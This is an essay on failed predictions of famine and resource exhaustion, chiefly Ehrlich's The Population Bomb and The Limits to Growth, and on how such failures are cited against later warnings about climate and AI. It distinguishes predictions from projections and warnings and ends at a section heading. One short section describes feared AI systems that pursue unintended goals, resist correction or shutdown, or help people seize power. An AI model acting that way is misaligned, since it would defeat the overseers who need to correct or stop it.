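# Failed predictions of famine and resource collapse, and their use against later warnings about the environment and AI

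## Background: the warnings of the late 1960s and 1970s

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several well-known scientists and writers warned that a growing world population would soon run short of food and raw materials. Some gave dates for the shortages. The worst of what they forecast did not happen, and critics have since cited those forecasts as a reason to doubt other warnings, first about pollution and climate and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI). How strong a reason they provide depends largely on what the forecasters actually said, and on whether the harm did not occur because they were wrong or because people acted to prevent it.

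### Why the alarm was reasonable

World population was growing faster than it ever had. According to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Growth Rates*, the yearly rate rose from about 1.5% in 1950–51 to more than 2% in the early 1960s, because death rates fell. Two per cent sounds small, but a quantity that grows by a constant percentage doubles at regular intervals, and the interval in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, one of the two most famous books of the period, set out the arithmetic. In 1650 the world held about half a billion people and needed nearly 250 years to double. In 1970 it held 3.6 billion, the rate was 2.1%, and the doubling time was 33 years. Most of the parents of the year 2000 were already alive, so a good part of the coming growth was certain whatever anyone did about birth rates. They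 expected around 7 billion people by 2000. (The actual figure was a little over 6 billion.)

The growth rate of the world's population had already peaked, at 2.3% in 1963, according to the United Nations figures used in Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. By 2020 it had fallen below 1%. But in 1968 it would have been hard to recognize a turning point from a few years of slight decline, because the rate had also dipped in 1959–60, when China's Great Leap Forward brought mass death and a collapse in births, and then risen again. As late as 1972, Meadows and colleagues described population growth as "super"-exponential, meaning that the percentage itself was still rising.

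The worry about food came largely from India. Drought cut the country's grain harvest from a record 88 million tons to 72 million in 1965–66, and in talks with the American government an Indian minister put the shortfall at 13 million tons or more for 480 million people, as Time reported. India imported almost 11 million tons, including over 8 million from the United States, and drew on its emergency reserves. Then the rains failed again in the north. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India*, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) estimated that India needed to import about 10 million tons that calendar year, and that more than 70 million people would face near famine without these imports. His figures should be read with some care because he was asking for money, though he had sent members of Congress from both parties to India to check them.

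India openly depended on American grain. According to The Globalist, when a reporter asked an Indian official about the country's stocks, the official replied, "Our reserves are in the grain elevators in Kansas." That attitude alarmed Johnson, who began to release food aid in small, short-term instalments to press India to invest in its own farming. Officials came to call this the "short-tether policy". In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House*, the embassy told Johnson that shipments under a sixty-day agreement would stop at the end of October, and that even a renewal signed the same day would leave a gap before new grain arrived.

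At least two causes of the crisis, the weather and a foreign government's decision to ration its help, therefore had little to do with the size of India's population. But there were also signs of a longer trend. Johnson told Congress that food production per head was flat or falling in much of the poorer world, and that no country had a real surplus left. About one person in four was hungry at the time, according to a United Nations estimate cited in Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Johnson's message also gave the best grounds for hope. India had begun planting high-yielding wheat from Mexico and new rice from Taiwan on a large scale, and Johnson thought modern science could get enough food from the land for everybody, provided that population policy also helped. A well-informed person in 1967 could have known all this, and it was not obvious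 whether the trend in food production or the new crops would matter more.

### Malthus's argument

The idea that people will outrun their food is much older. It is named after the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, who set it out in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He assumed that people need food and will go on having children. Unchecked, he argued, population grows geometrically, doubling every 25 years, as he believed it had done in the United States. Food, on his most generous assumption, grows arithmetically, by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He put Britain's population at seven million, with just enough food for them. After *n* periods of 25 years, there would be 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (*n* + 1) million. Food would keep pace for the first 25 years, but after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

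Malthus used the 77 million people left without food to show that something must hold population down all the time, not to forecast a future population, since people without food do not survive to be counted. He wrote that this "constantly operating check" works through hunger, disease and late marriage. In the cycle he described, population rises, wages fall and food becomes more expensive, so the poor put off marrying. Farmers use the cheap labour to break new ground, and the cycle begins again. Malthus gave no year for a disaster because he thought the misery was already there, but his argument is popularly remembered as a prophecy of doom. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, the environmental historian Bill Kovarik (2026) writes of a Malthusian "catastrophe" that new crops and farming methods put off in the nineteenth century, and adds that "Malthusian" became a word for excessive gloom. Those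 improvements actually undermined Malthus's claim that food production can grow only by fixed steps. Below, "Malthusian argument" means any claim that population growth will outrun food or other resources, with or without a date.

### The people and what they claimed

Predictions of a sudden crash, rather than constant pressure, came in the twentieth century. In *Road to Survival* (1948), the ecologist William Vogt argued that humans obey the same biological laws as other species, and that a species which exhausts its resources crashes. Paul Ehrlich was among the students who passed the book around at the University of Pennsylvania. He later became a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, where he lectured on population. He went on to speak to alumni groups and on local radio, until David Brower, head of the conservation group the Sierra Club, asked him for a quick book that might influence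 the 1968 election. Paul and his wife Anne Ehrlich drafted *The Population Bomb* from his lecture notes in about three weeks. Paul later told Smithsonian magazine that only his name went on the cover because the publisher thought books with one author got more attention. The Ehrlichs claimed that the fight to feed the world was already lost and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

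Hardly anyone noticed *The Population Bomb* at first. It took off in 1970, after Paul Ehrlich proved funny and blunt on *The Tonight Show*, then among the most popular programmes on American television. He was less of an outlier than his later reputation suggests. Kovarik names the chemist and novelist C. P. Snow and the oceanographer Roger Revelle among older scientists who had also warned that population might outgrow the food supply. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for the new high-yielding wheats, agreed in his Nobel lecture that these had only bought time. Some in the environmental movement disagreed with Ehrlich, including the biologist Barry Commoner, who blamed badly chosen technology far more than population.

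The Club of Rome began in April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, brought thirty scientists, economists, officials and businessmen together in Rome to discuss what they called the predicament of mankind. The meeting led to an informal club of about seventy members. Two years later Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed them a computer model of the whole world, and the club commissioned a fuller one. A team under Dennis Meadows built this model, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. It traced how population, food production, industry, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources affect one another over as much as a century. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues claimed that if growth in all five continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably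 ending in a sudden fall in population and industry. They also claimed that people could still avoid this by changing course.

Their best-known opponent, the American economist Julian Simon, had at first agreed with them and worked on ways to market birth control. He changed his mind after reading economists who found no historical evidence that population growth held economies back. In his 1980 *Science* article "Resources, Population, Environment: An Oversupply of False Bad News", Simon claimed that food, energy and other resources had been getting less scarce, and that additional people would probably raise living standards in the long run. Past data supported the claim about scarcity, but he relied on models, as his opponents did, for the claim about living standards. The same year, he and Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals, and Simon won.

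### Predictions, projections, warnings and false alarms

These people made different kinds of statements, and much of the later quarrel comes from treating them as the same kind. Suppose an engineer inspects the dam above a town in 1970 and finds cracks.

The engineer might say, "The dam will fail by 1980." That is a dated prediction: a statement that something will happen by a stated time, so that anybody can see if it fails. If the dam is still standing when 1980 ends, the engineer was wrong, and the reason makes no difference. The town may have rebuilt the whole wall in 1975. The prediction is false all the same, because it left no room for rebuilding. (One might think better of the engineer in that case, but the sentence stays false.)

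Or the engineer might say, "The dam will fail by 1980 if the rain continues at this rate." This is a projection, a statement of what would follow from certain assumptions, without a claim that they will hold. Climate scientists use the word this way. The glossary entry that the Swiss climate service NCCS reprints in *Projection* describes projections as conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true, and the German sea-ice site Meereisportal summarizes them as "if X, then Y". Refuting the engineer would now require ten years of heavy rain and a dam that still stands. If the rain slackens in 1973, the dam's survival is no evidence either way, although other engineers can still check the calculation for mistakes.

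*Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, classes a projection as a forecast or prediction once someone labels it "most likely". This is easy to do without noticing, but whoever does it must answer for the claim as a prediction. Ehrlich went from projection to prediction more than once, as Smithsonian magazine notes.

A conditional warning is a statement that harm will follow unless people take a named action. For example, an engineer might warn, "The dam will fail unless the town repairs it." The engineer is wrong if the town does nothing and the dam holds. If the town repairs the dam, nobody finds out whether the engineer was right, since the dam might have held anyway. The warning also has no date, so even if the town never repairs the dam, the engineer can keep saying that it will fail later. If the warning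 were "The dam will fail by 1980 unless the town repairs it," the engineer would be wrong if the unrepaired dam held past 1980.

In 1967 President Johnson gave Congress two warnings, one easier to test than the other. He said more than 70 million Indians would face near famine that year without large imports. That warning included a number, a year and an action, but Congress approved more grain, so it was never fully tested. He also said that without voluntary population programmes, the nations of the world would be unable to keep up with the food problem, however generous they were. It is hard to think of anything that could have shown this to be false by a particular year.

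A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not occur. The term describes only the outcome. If the dam is standing in 1981, a family who sold their house and moved uphill has lived through a false alarm, whichever of the three sentences they heard, and even if repairs saved the valley. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it deeply unfair to mock people because the disaster they warned of did not happen. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). He had a point, but an engineer who simply misread the cracks can say the same thing afterwards. Accepting the defence requires evidence that somebody repaired the dam and that it would otherwise have failed. Crediting the engineer with saving the town also requires some reason to think that the warning prompted the repair.

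### AI risk advocates and AI timelines

AI risk advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people must act to prevent it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research led to today's systems, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of them fear most that companies will build systems that are better than humans at planning and science, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and can no longer be corrected or switched off. Some think this could kill everyone. Others worry more about people using such systems to make weapons or seize power.

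An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a range of probabilities over years, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. It dates an ability rather than a disaster, so a person can expect very capable AI soon and also expect things to go well. It is also harder to refute than a flat prediction that a disaster will happen by 1980. If 2030 passes without the stated ability, that doesn't refute a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance, and it would take many such forecasts to learn whether that person's 20% can be trusted.

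## The Population Bomb: what it predicted and why the famines did not come

### What Ehrlich forecast, and how firmly

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) predicted on its first page that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Ehrlich wrote that larger harvests might save many lives, but would bring only a temporary reprieve without population control. Failed warnings are usually defended on the grounds that people heeded them and acted, but Ehrlich had ruled out that defense by saying that it was too late for action to prevent the famines.

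Further into the book, Ehrlich was less sure. He found it difficult to guess how large the famines would be, though he insisted that "there will be famines". A few pages later he wrote that if the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists, and that people should plan as if they were right. This is much easier to defend than the first page, since it can be sensible to prepare for a famine without being certain of one, but people remember the first page. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, the book had gone through 20 reprints by 1971 and sold more than two million copies.

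In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich changed the date, writing that the hundreds of millions would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s". He also raised his estimate of how many people were already starving. In 1968 he had put it at at least three and a half million people a year, a figure from a campaign group called the Population Crisis Committee. In 1971 he expected at least ten million deaths in each year of the decade. The new figure came from a different source, a book called *The Hungry Future*, and did not mean that hunger had tripled in three years. Both editions said, in almost the same sentence, that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", which meant 1977 in the first and 1980 in the second.

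The book also has three scenarios, which Ehrlich introduced as "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, famine in China leads to a wider war in Asia, and fallout from Chinese nuclear devices kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends in 1980 with a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt in 1974, as many as half a billion people starve, and the rich countries begin to rebuild the poor ones in 1985. He challenged readers to come up with anything more optimistic. It would be unfair to count the wars as failed predictions, but mass famine occurs in all three scenarios, and Ehrlich had already predicted it without qualification. He also wrote that the scenarios described "the kinds of disasters that will occur".

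Ehrlich made other statements with specific dates in these years. "Eco-Catastrophe!", published in *Ramparts* in 1969, is mostly a story told from the future, in which the oceans die in the summer of 1979. He also called this a scenario, but in the commentary that followed he wrote in his own voice that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history were already alive. Bernard Dixon reported in *New Scientist* in 1971 that Ehrlich had told an audience of British biologists he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money means a probability of one half, so England's survival does not strictly refute him, although people who gave England a better chance made a more accurate forecast. Ehrlich later conceded that he would have lost the bet. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant that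 the planet would lose its capacity to support humanity. He attached no odds or conditions to this prediction, and its deadline passed in 1985.

William and Paul Paddock had already put a nearer date in the title of their book *Famine 1975!* (1967). The brothers, a plant scientist and a retired diplomat, expected the United States to have far too little grain to give everyone who needed it, so it would have to choose who received it. They proposed triage, the method army doctors use when they have more wounded than they can treat. The doctors leave aside those who will die anyway and those who will live anyway, and treat those for whom prompt help makes the difference. In Ehrlich's summary, Libya could buy food with its oil money, West Pakistan might become self-sufficient with help, and India was probably beyond saving, in which case it should get no more food. The Paddocks also listed Egypt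 and Haiti as hopeless. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of their plan. He suggested sorting regions as well as countries, so that West Pakistan, for example, might receive aid and East Pakistan might not.

### What happened

The world death rate fell. The table gives rounded estimates from the United Nations and its Food and Agriculture Organization for around the time the book was published, for 1985, when the fifteen-year period in Ehrlich's prediction ended, and for the most recent years.

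| | Late 1960s | 1985 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Children per woman | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Food supply per person (kilocalories per day) | 2,350 | 2,650 | 3,000 |

A famine on the scale Ehrlich described would be obvious in these figures. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million. If that many people had starved over the 1970s, there would have been an average of 20 million extra deaths a year. In a world of about 4 billion people, that would have raised the annual death rate from about 12 per 1,000 to about 17. The actual rate was below 11 by the end of the decade.

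Counts of famine deaths are rough, because hungry people mostly die of infections and governments hide famines. The usual estimates add up to more than 15 million deaths in the 1960s, two to four million in the 1970s and one to two million in the 1980s. Nearly all the deaths in the 1960s were in China after the Great Leap Forward, in a famine that was the worst of Ehrlich's lifetime and ended before he wrote the book. No decade since has come near the 1960s total, although war brought famine to parts of Sudan in 2024 and to Gaza in 2025.

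People did starve in the 1970s. Years of drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, ruined herds and harvests and killed perhaps 100,000 people by 1974. Drought in northern Ethiopia killed a similar number or more, while the emperor's government kept quiet about it. Hunger killed hundreds of thousands of Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge.

The famine that most resembled Ehrlich's forecast came in 1974 in Bangladesh, the former East Pakistan, which was crowded, very poor and growing fast. The government admitted to 26,000 deaths, and later estimates run as high as 1.5 million. Yet the economist Amartya Sen, in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), found that Bangladesh had more food grain per person in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as fear of a shortage drove up the price of rice, so they could not afford the food that was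 available. The United States made the famine worse by delaying food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. Population growth may well have helped to create so many landless labourers, but the country had enough grain to go round, contrary to Ehrlich's prediction.

### Why the forecast failed

Ehrlich argued that population in the poor countries would keep growing at 2 or 3% a year, and that births would not fall in time because people there wanted large families. He thought their farmers could not keep up, since nearly all the good land was already in use, and that the exporting countries had no surplus left to fill the gap. He was right about near-term population growth, and more or less right about land, because the area planted with cereals has grown only slightly since 1968. But he greatly underestimated how much more food existing farmland could produce. World cereal yields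 per hectare have more than doubled.

Ehrlich wrote that the new seeds had more potential than any other current programme to reduce the coming famines, and he reported an estimate that farmers had planted 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 crop year. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with plenty of fertilizer its head of grain becomes so heavy that it pulls the stalk over and spoils. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico crossed wheat with a Japanese dwarf variety to produce short plants that stood up under the weight and put more of their growth into grain. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short rice that worked in much the same way. India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed wheat that year. Its government offered farmers guaranteed prices and cheaper fertilizer, and farmers sank wells to water the crop. These changes soon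 became known as the Green Revolution.

Ehrlich had reasonable grounds to discount the promise of the new seeds. An unknown disease might sweep through a variety that farmers had planted everywhere after little testing. The seeds suited only irrigated land, and small farmers lacked credit. He concluded that it would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the seeds had been shown to work, and he quoted several such estimates for India.

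These predictions failed quickly. Louis Bean thought India's harvest had peaked at 93 to 95 million tons in 1967–68, and gave odds of two to one that the next two or three harvests would fall between 88 and 96 million. India harvested 94 million tons in 1968–69, more than 99 million the year after and 108 million in 1970–71. The wheat crop had nearly doubled in six years. Another expert, Raymond Ewell, predicted that India would add 200 million people in thirteen years and could not possibly feed them by 1980. It added about 180 million and fed its people no worse than before. Madan Kaul, an Indian diplomat, had hoped that India would be self-sufficient by 1971. Ehrlich called that a fantasy, and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who believed it. India stopped importing subsidized American grain at the end of 1971, but had to buy grain abroad again after the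 monsoon failed in 1972, so Kaul's hope was only partly met. India, which the Paddocks had written off, has grown enough grain for itself in most years since and is now the world's largest exporter of rice.

Ehrlich also underestimated how much food the exporting countries could grow. In 1968 he wrote that America's surpluses were gone and that there was little prospect of a massive increase in output. In the 1971 edition he explained that world food production had not grown in 1969 largely because rich countries had deliberately cut production after failing to sell the great surpluses of 1968. He thought this reflected badly on the world's conscience, and it did, because hungry people could not afford the grain. But it also meant that exporters could grow much more whenever someone would pay for it.

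In 1972 harvests failed in the Soviet Union, India and the Sahel at about the same time, and for two years Ehrlich's forecast looked as if it might come true. The Soviet Union bought enormous quantities of American grain, much as Ehrlich had expected importers with money to do. The price of wheat roughly tripled, and American food aid shrank when poor countries most needed it. The high prices led farmers in the United States and elsewhere to plant idle land, and prices fell later in the decade. Trade and spare land prevented a much larger disaster, though they did little for people too poor to buy food.

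Ehrlich was also wrong about birth rates. He wrote in 1968 that family planning "doesn't work" because it helps couples have the number of children they want, and couples in poor countries wanted too many. Birth rates in industrial countries had fallen as people grew richer, which demographers call the demographic transition. In 1971 Ehrlich saw no sign of it in most poor countries. He compared people encouraged by falling birth rates to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and thinks spring is coming.

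When *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, women in South Korea, Taiwan, Costa Rica and several other countries were already having fewer children, and most of Asia and Latin America soon followed. Ehrlich calculated that Costa Rica's population would double between 1966 and 1983 if the trend continued, but it grew by about 60%. Parents tend to want fewer children once most children survive and need schooling, and contraceptives made smaller families possible. Indian women now have about two children on average, down from nearly six. In China the average fell by more than half during the 1970s, before the one-child policy, though officials there put heavy pressure on couples to have fewer children.

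More food, rather than falling fertility, explains why there was no great famine in the 1970s. Having fewer babies hardly changes how much a country eats for the first ten years or so, and the world's population in 1980 was close to what demographers had projected in the 1960s. Falling fertility mattered later. If women had kept having five children each, the extra grain might only have delayed famine, as Ehrlich expected. Instead, food production grew faster than population in every decade from the 1960s to the 2000s, and the gap widened.

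### The Ehrlichs' defence

Paul and Anne Ehrlich never withdrew the book, and people were still arguing over it in the obituaries when Paul died in 2026. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that its basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. But they admitted that its scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, and regretted including them because critics kept treating them as predictions. They also said the famines had been smaller than they had expected from reading the agricultural literature, and credited the Green Revolution. Paul gave the same explanation in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, saying that the new crops had been more successful than they expected and had made more food available.

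That is a fair account of the largest mistake, but the claim that the book was right in substance and merely early is harder to accept. The Ehrlichs argue that farmers have grown the extra food by draining groundwater, wearing out soil and warming the climate, so humanity is using up resources faster than they are replaced and will have to stop. In a 2015 interview for a New York Times documentary, Paul said that ecologists have a very different sense of timing from ordinary people. The collapse may still be coming, but a prediction that it will come eventually is different from the one he made in 1968, and no year could show it to be false. Food per person was rising and the death rate was falling, so the world was moving away from the predicted famine rather than approaching it more slowly than he thought. Some other parts of the book have lasted much better, including his account of how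 spraying kills the predators of insect pests while the pests evolve resistance.

The Ehrlichs also pointed out that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That total is on the scale the book predicted, but it covers forty years instead of ten. It also includes deaths from long-term malnutrition, which by Ehrlich's own figures was already killing millions of people a year when he wrote, so the prediction counted this way could have come true without any famine.

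The remaining defence, that the warning helped to prevent what it described, does not hold. Ehrlich's opening page excludes it, as noted. Even if one reads him more generously, as warning of mass famine unless governments took up population control, hardly anyone took the action he called for, and the famine still did not come. By population control he did not mean family planning. He wanted a powerful federal Department of Population and Environment, food aid on condition of population control, and a joint programme by the rich countries to develop selected areas of the poor ones. He put the chance that Americans would do what was needed at home at about one in a thousand, or one in a hundred if his readers worked at it. Americans did not do it, and the joint programme never existed.

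The dates are also evidence against the idea that Ehrlich helped bring about the better harvests. The Rockefeller Foundation had started the Mexican breeding programme in the 1940s, India imported the seed in 1966, and few people had heard of *The Population Bomb* before 1970. Ehrlich did call for agricultural research stations and for training farmers in poor countries, and governments and foundations did a lot of both. On food aid, he recommended roughly the opposite of what helped. American grain kept India fed through 1966 and 1967 while its farmers were switching to the new wheat, and the Paddocks' plan would have stopped those shipments.

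Ehrlich has a better claim to have influenced population programmes. He was the first president of Zero Population Growth, a lobbying group in Washington, and few people did more to make the subject respectable on American television. But federal spending on birth control was already rising before he became famous. By his own figures, agencies spent $33 million in 1967 and planned to spend $56 million in 1968. He may have made it easier for Congress to keep increasing the sum. That would be a real contribution, because some of the money paid for contraceptives that women wanted, although he had dismissed programmes of this kind.

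### Sterilization in India

The last chapter of *The Population Bomb* is called "What if I'm wrong?" Ehrlich answered with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because a believer loses nothing if there is none. He wrote that following his advice would save the world if he was right, and would still leave people "better fed, better housed, and happier" if he was wrong. That is true of research stations, but not of cutting off food aid to India or sterilizing people against their will, both of which he also supported.

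In the 1960s Sripati Chandrasekhar, an Indian demographer and government minister, suggested compulsory sterilization for every man with three or more children. Ehrlich cited an estimate that the operations would take 1,000 surgeons eight years. He thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He accepted that this might be coercion, "but coercion in a good cause."

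Within ten years India did something close to this. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took up sterilization as a personal cause, and officials set quotas for districts and even for schoolteachers. In some places the police rounded men up. In Delhi, people whose homes the government had demolished could often get a new plot only by producing a sterilization certificate. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, who studied the files and interviewed residents for *Unsettling Memories* (2003), found that some residents had paid poorer people to have the operation in their place. Doctors sterilized more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths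 connected with the operations and 548 complaints that the authorities had sterilized unmarried people. Voters turned Gandhi out of office in March 1977, and the next year the number of operations fell below a million.

India's coercive population control had causes beyond *The Population Bomb*, though Smithsonian magazine introduced its history of the book by saying that it had triggered a wave of repression. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and Chandrasekhar made his proposal before Ehrlich published anything about it. *Fatal Misconception* (2008), by the historian Matthew Connelly, traces the campaign to a much wider movement of American foundations, United Nations agencies, aid officials and the World Bank. For two decades they had told governments that population growth was an emergency and had helped pay for programmes run by numerical targets. When India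 turned to force, they mostly kept quiet or approved. President Johnson had also used food aid to press India on both population and farming. Connelly gives a large role to Indians as well, including planners who saw the fertility of the poor as an obstacle to development.

Many other governments heard the same warnings and took the same money without rounding people up for sterilization. India's forced sterilizations seem to have also required the Emergency, when neither courts nor newspapers could restrain officials with quotas to fill. There is little evidence that Ehrlich's book in particular influenced anyone in the Indian government. But he had recommended compulsory sterilization in print because he was certain of a famine that did not come, and critics who hold that against him are reading him correctly.

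## The Limits to Growth: what the model said and how it was remembered

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that the world would run out of oil and gold before 2000, though many people remember it that way and the book left itself open to that reading. Ehrlich had stated flatly that hundreds of millions of people would starve, whereas Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to work out what would follow from various assumptions. Most of the crises in their results occur in the twenty-first century. The story about oil and gold comes from a table of mineral reserves in an earlier chapter, which the model hardly used. The model did have serious weaknesses, most of which economists found within about a year, but the supposed forecast about oil and gold was not one of them.

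### How World3 works

World3 tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Each quantity is a total or an average for the whole world. The model has no countries, trade or wars. A single pollutant represents all long-lived poisons, such as lead, mercury and pesticides, and a single resource represents every metal and fuel. About a hundred causal links connect the quantities, and the computer uses the values at one moment to calculate the values at the next.

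Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. People have children, who grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machines, some of which go into new factories. If nothing holds them back, population and capital grow exponentially. Other loops slow this growth. When population grows faster than the food supply, each person eats less and the death rate rises. As miners use up the best ores, industry has to put more of its capital into mining to get the same amount of metal, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

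If these restraints acted at once, growth would slow gradually to a stop, but in World3 they act late. A young population includes many future parents, so it can keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having only two children each. Some pollutants take 20 years to make anyone ill. In a separate study of the pesticide DDT, the team assumed that farmers would begin cutting their use of it in 1970 and stop by 2000. The amount in fish still rose for more than ten years and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995.

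Meadows and colleagues argued that a fast-growing population or industry will pass the level the earth can support before the consequences slow it down, and will then have to shrink. They called this overshoot. They compared growing under this delay to driving blindfolded while a passenger gives directions, which is safe only at low speed. Overshoot also does lasting damage, because people use up soil and ore in the meantime, leaving the earth able to support fewer people than it could have.

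### What the runs showed

In the standard run, people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. Industry grows until mining takes so much capital that investment no longer keeps up with wear and tear. Factories then decline, along with the farms and hospitals that depend on them for fertilizer, fuel and equipment. Population responds after a delay, so it keeps growing for a while before falling as food and medical care run short.

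*The Limits to Growth* deliberately leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and keeps the years vague. It says that the exact timing is meaningless and that the significant result is that growth ends well before 2100. The team's 1974 technical report is more specific. According to the summary in EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, food and industrial output per person both peak in 2015, population peaks around 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level.

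*The Limits to Growth* assumed that the world had enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Because the world might have more, it also tested double that amount, and then added one technical improvement after another, most of them starting in 1975. Growth still ended before 2100 in each of these runs, though for different reasons.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run short |
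| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling cuts the need for new material by three-quarters | Pollution |
| All of that, and industry and farms emit a quarter as much pollution per unit of output | Farmland runs out, then food |
| All of that, and land yields twice as much | Pollution again, because industry grows so much larger |
| All of that, and parents have only the children they want | Soil erosion, resource shortages and pollution together |

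*The Limits to Growth* could prevent the decline in its model only by stopping growth itself. Holding population constant from 1975 did not work, because industry grew even faster and used up the resources. Holding both population and industrial capital constant prevented a collapse, but shortages gradually reduced output. Adding recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting machines, better care of the soil and a shift from goods to services kept the model world stable. It had slightly more people than in 1970 and an average income of about $1,800 a year, which was the European average at the time and three times the world average.

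*The Limits to Growth* acknowledged that nobody could suddenly stop population growth in 1975. In a less drastic run, couples wanted two children on average and could avoid having more, while society kept industrial output per person near its 1975 level. The result was also stable, with more people and somewhat less for each person. But when the same policies began in 2000, the world used as many resources during the 25-year delay as in 125 years of the earlier run, and it ran into shortages before 2100.

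*The Limits to Growth* said, "None of these computer outputs is a prediction." Its stated aim was to understand the general shape of events, as someone who throws a ball in the air knows that it will rise, slow down and fall, but not exactly where it will land. Other passages were less cautious. The book said that if nothing major changed, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It also called a sudden, uncontrollable decline the most probable result, which made that decline a prediction by the IPCC's definition. The prediction is conditional and its deadline is about 2072, so nobody can judge it right or wrong yet.

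### The table of mineral reserves

The famous table appears much earlier, in a chapter on how quickly exponential growth can use up a fixed supply. It lists the known reserves of 19 metals and fuels, with figures mostly from the US Bureau of Mines. Known reserves are the amount that geologists had found and companies could profitably extract at the time. Dividing them by annual consumption gives the number of years they would last at constant use, which was 11 for gold and 31 for oil.

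Consumption was growing, however, so the authors also calculated how long the reserves would last if it went on growing at the same rate. Suppose the world uses one unit of a mineral per year now, and use grows continuously at a rate *r*. After *T* years it will have used a total of (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* units. If the reserves would last *s* years at constant use, they contain *s* units. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives the formula under the table:

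*T* = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*

For gold, *s* is 11 and *r* is 0.041, or 4.1% a year. Then *rs* + 1 is 1.451, and dividing its natural logarithm, 0.372, by 0.041 gives about 9 years. *The Limits to Growth* repeated the calculation with five times the reserves to allow for large new discoveries. This raises *s* to 55 and the answer to about 29 years.

| | Growth in use per year | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
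|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The table shows how little the size of the supply matters when use grows exponentially. Five times as much chromium would last 2,100 years at constant use, but only 154 if use kept growing. This is also why doubling the resources in World3 made so little difference. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use runs out in 60, and one twice as large runs out in 76.

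Meadows and colleagues were careless in calling the figures for growing use the "probable lifetime" of each resource if the growth continued, and in writing that copper "would actually last only 21 years". In the next paragraph they explained that the real supply would depend on much more complicated factors, including prices, new mining technology and substitute materials. They had modelled these separately for a metal like chromium, and in that model the supply lasted 125 years, or 145 if new discoveries doubled it. They concluded that most of the important minerals would be extremely costly in 100 years' time, around 2070, if demand kept growing exponentially, but not that any would run out.

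The calculation for gold was right in one sense. The table lists about 11,000 tonnes of known reserves, and miners had dug up at least that much by the end of the 1970s. Gold didn't run out, because they had found more in the meantime. They have now extracted more than ten times the amount in the table, and the world has used about three times the amount of oil listed. Mining companies explore when they expect to need new deposits, so known reserves are replenished over time and don't measure the total amount in the ground. The assumption about demand could fail too, as it did for mercury. *The Limits to Growth* cited mercury's price, which had risen by 500% in 20 years, as a sign of growing scarcity. The price collapsed within a few years as users gave up the poisonous metal.

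### How the table became a failed forecast

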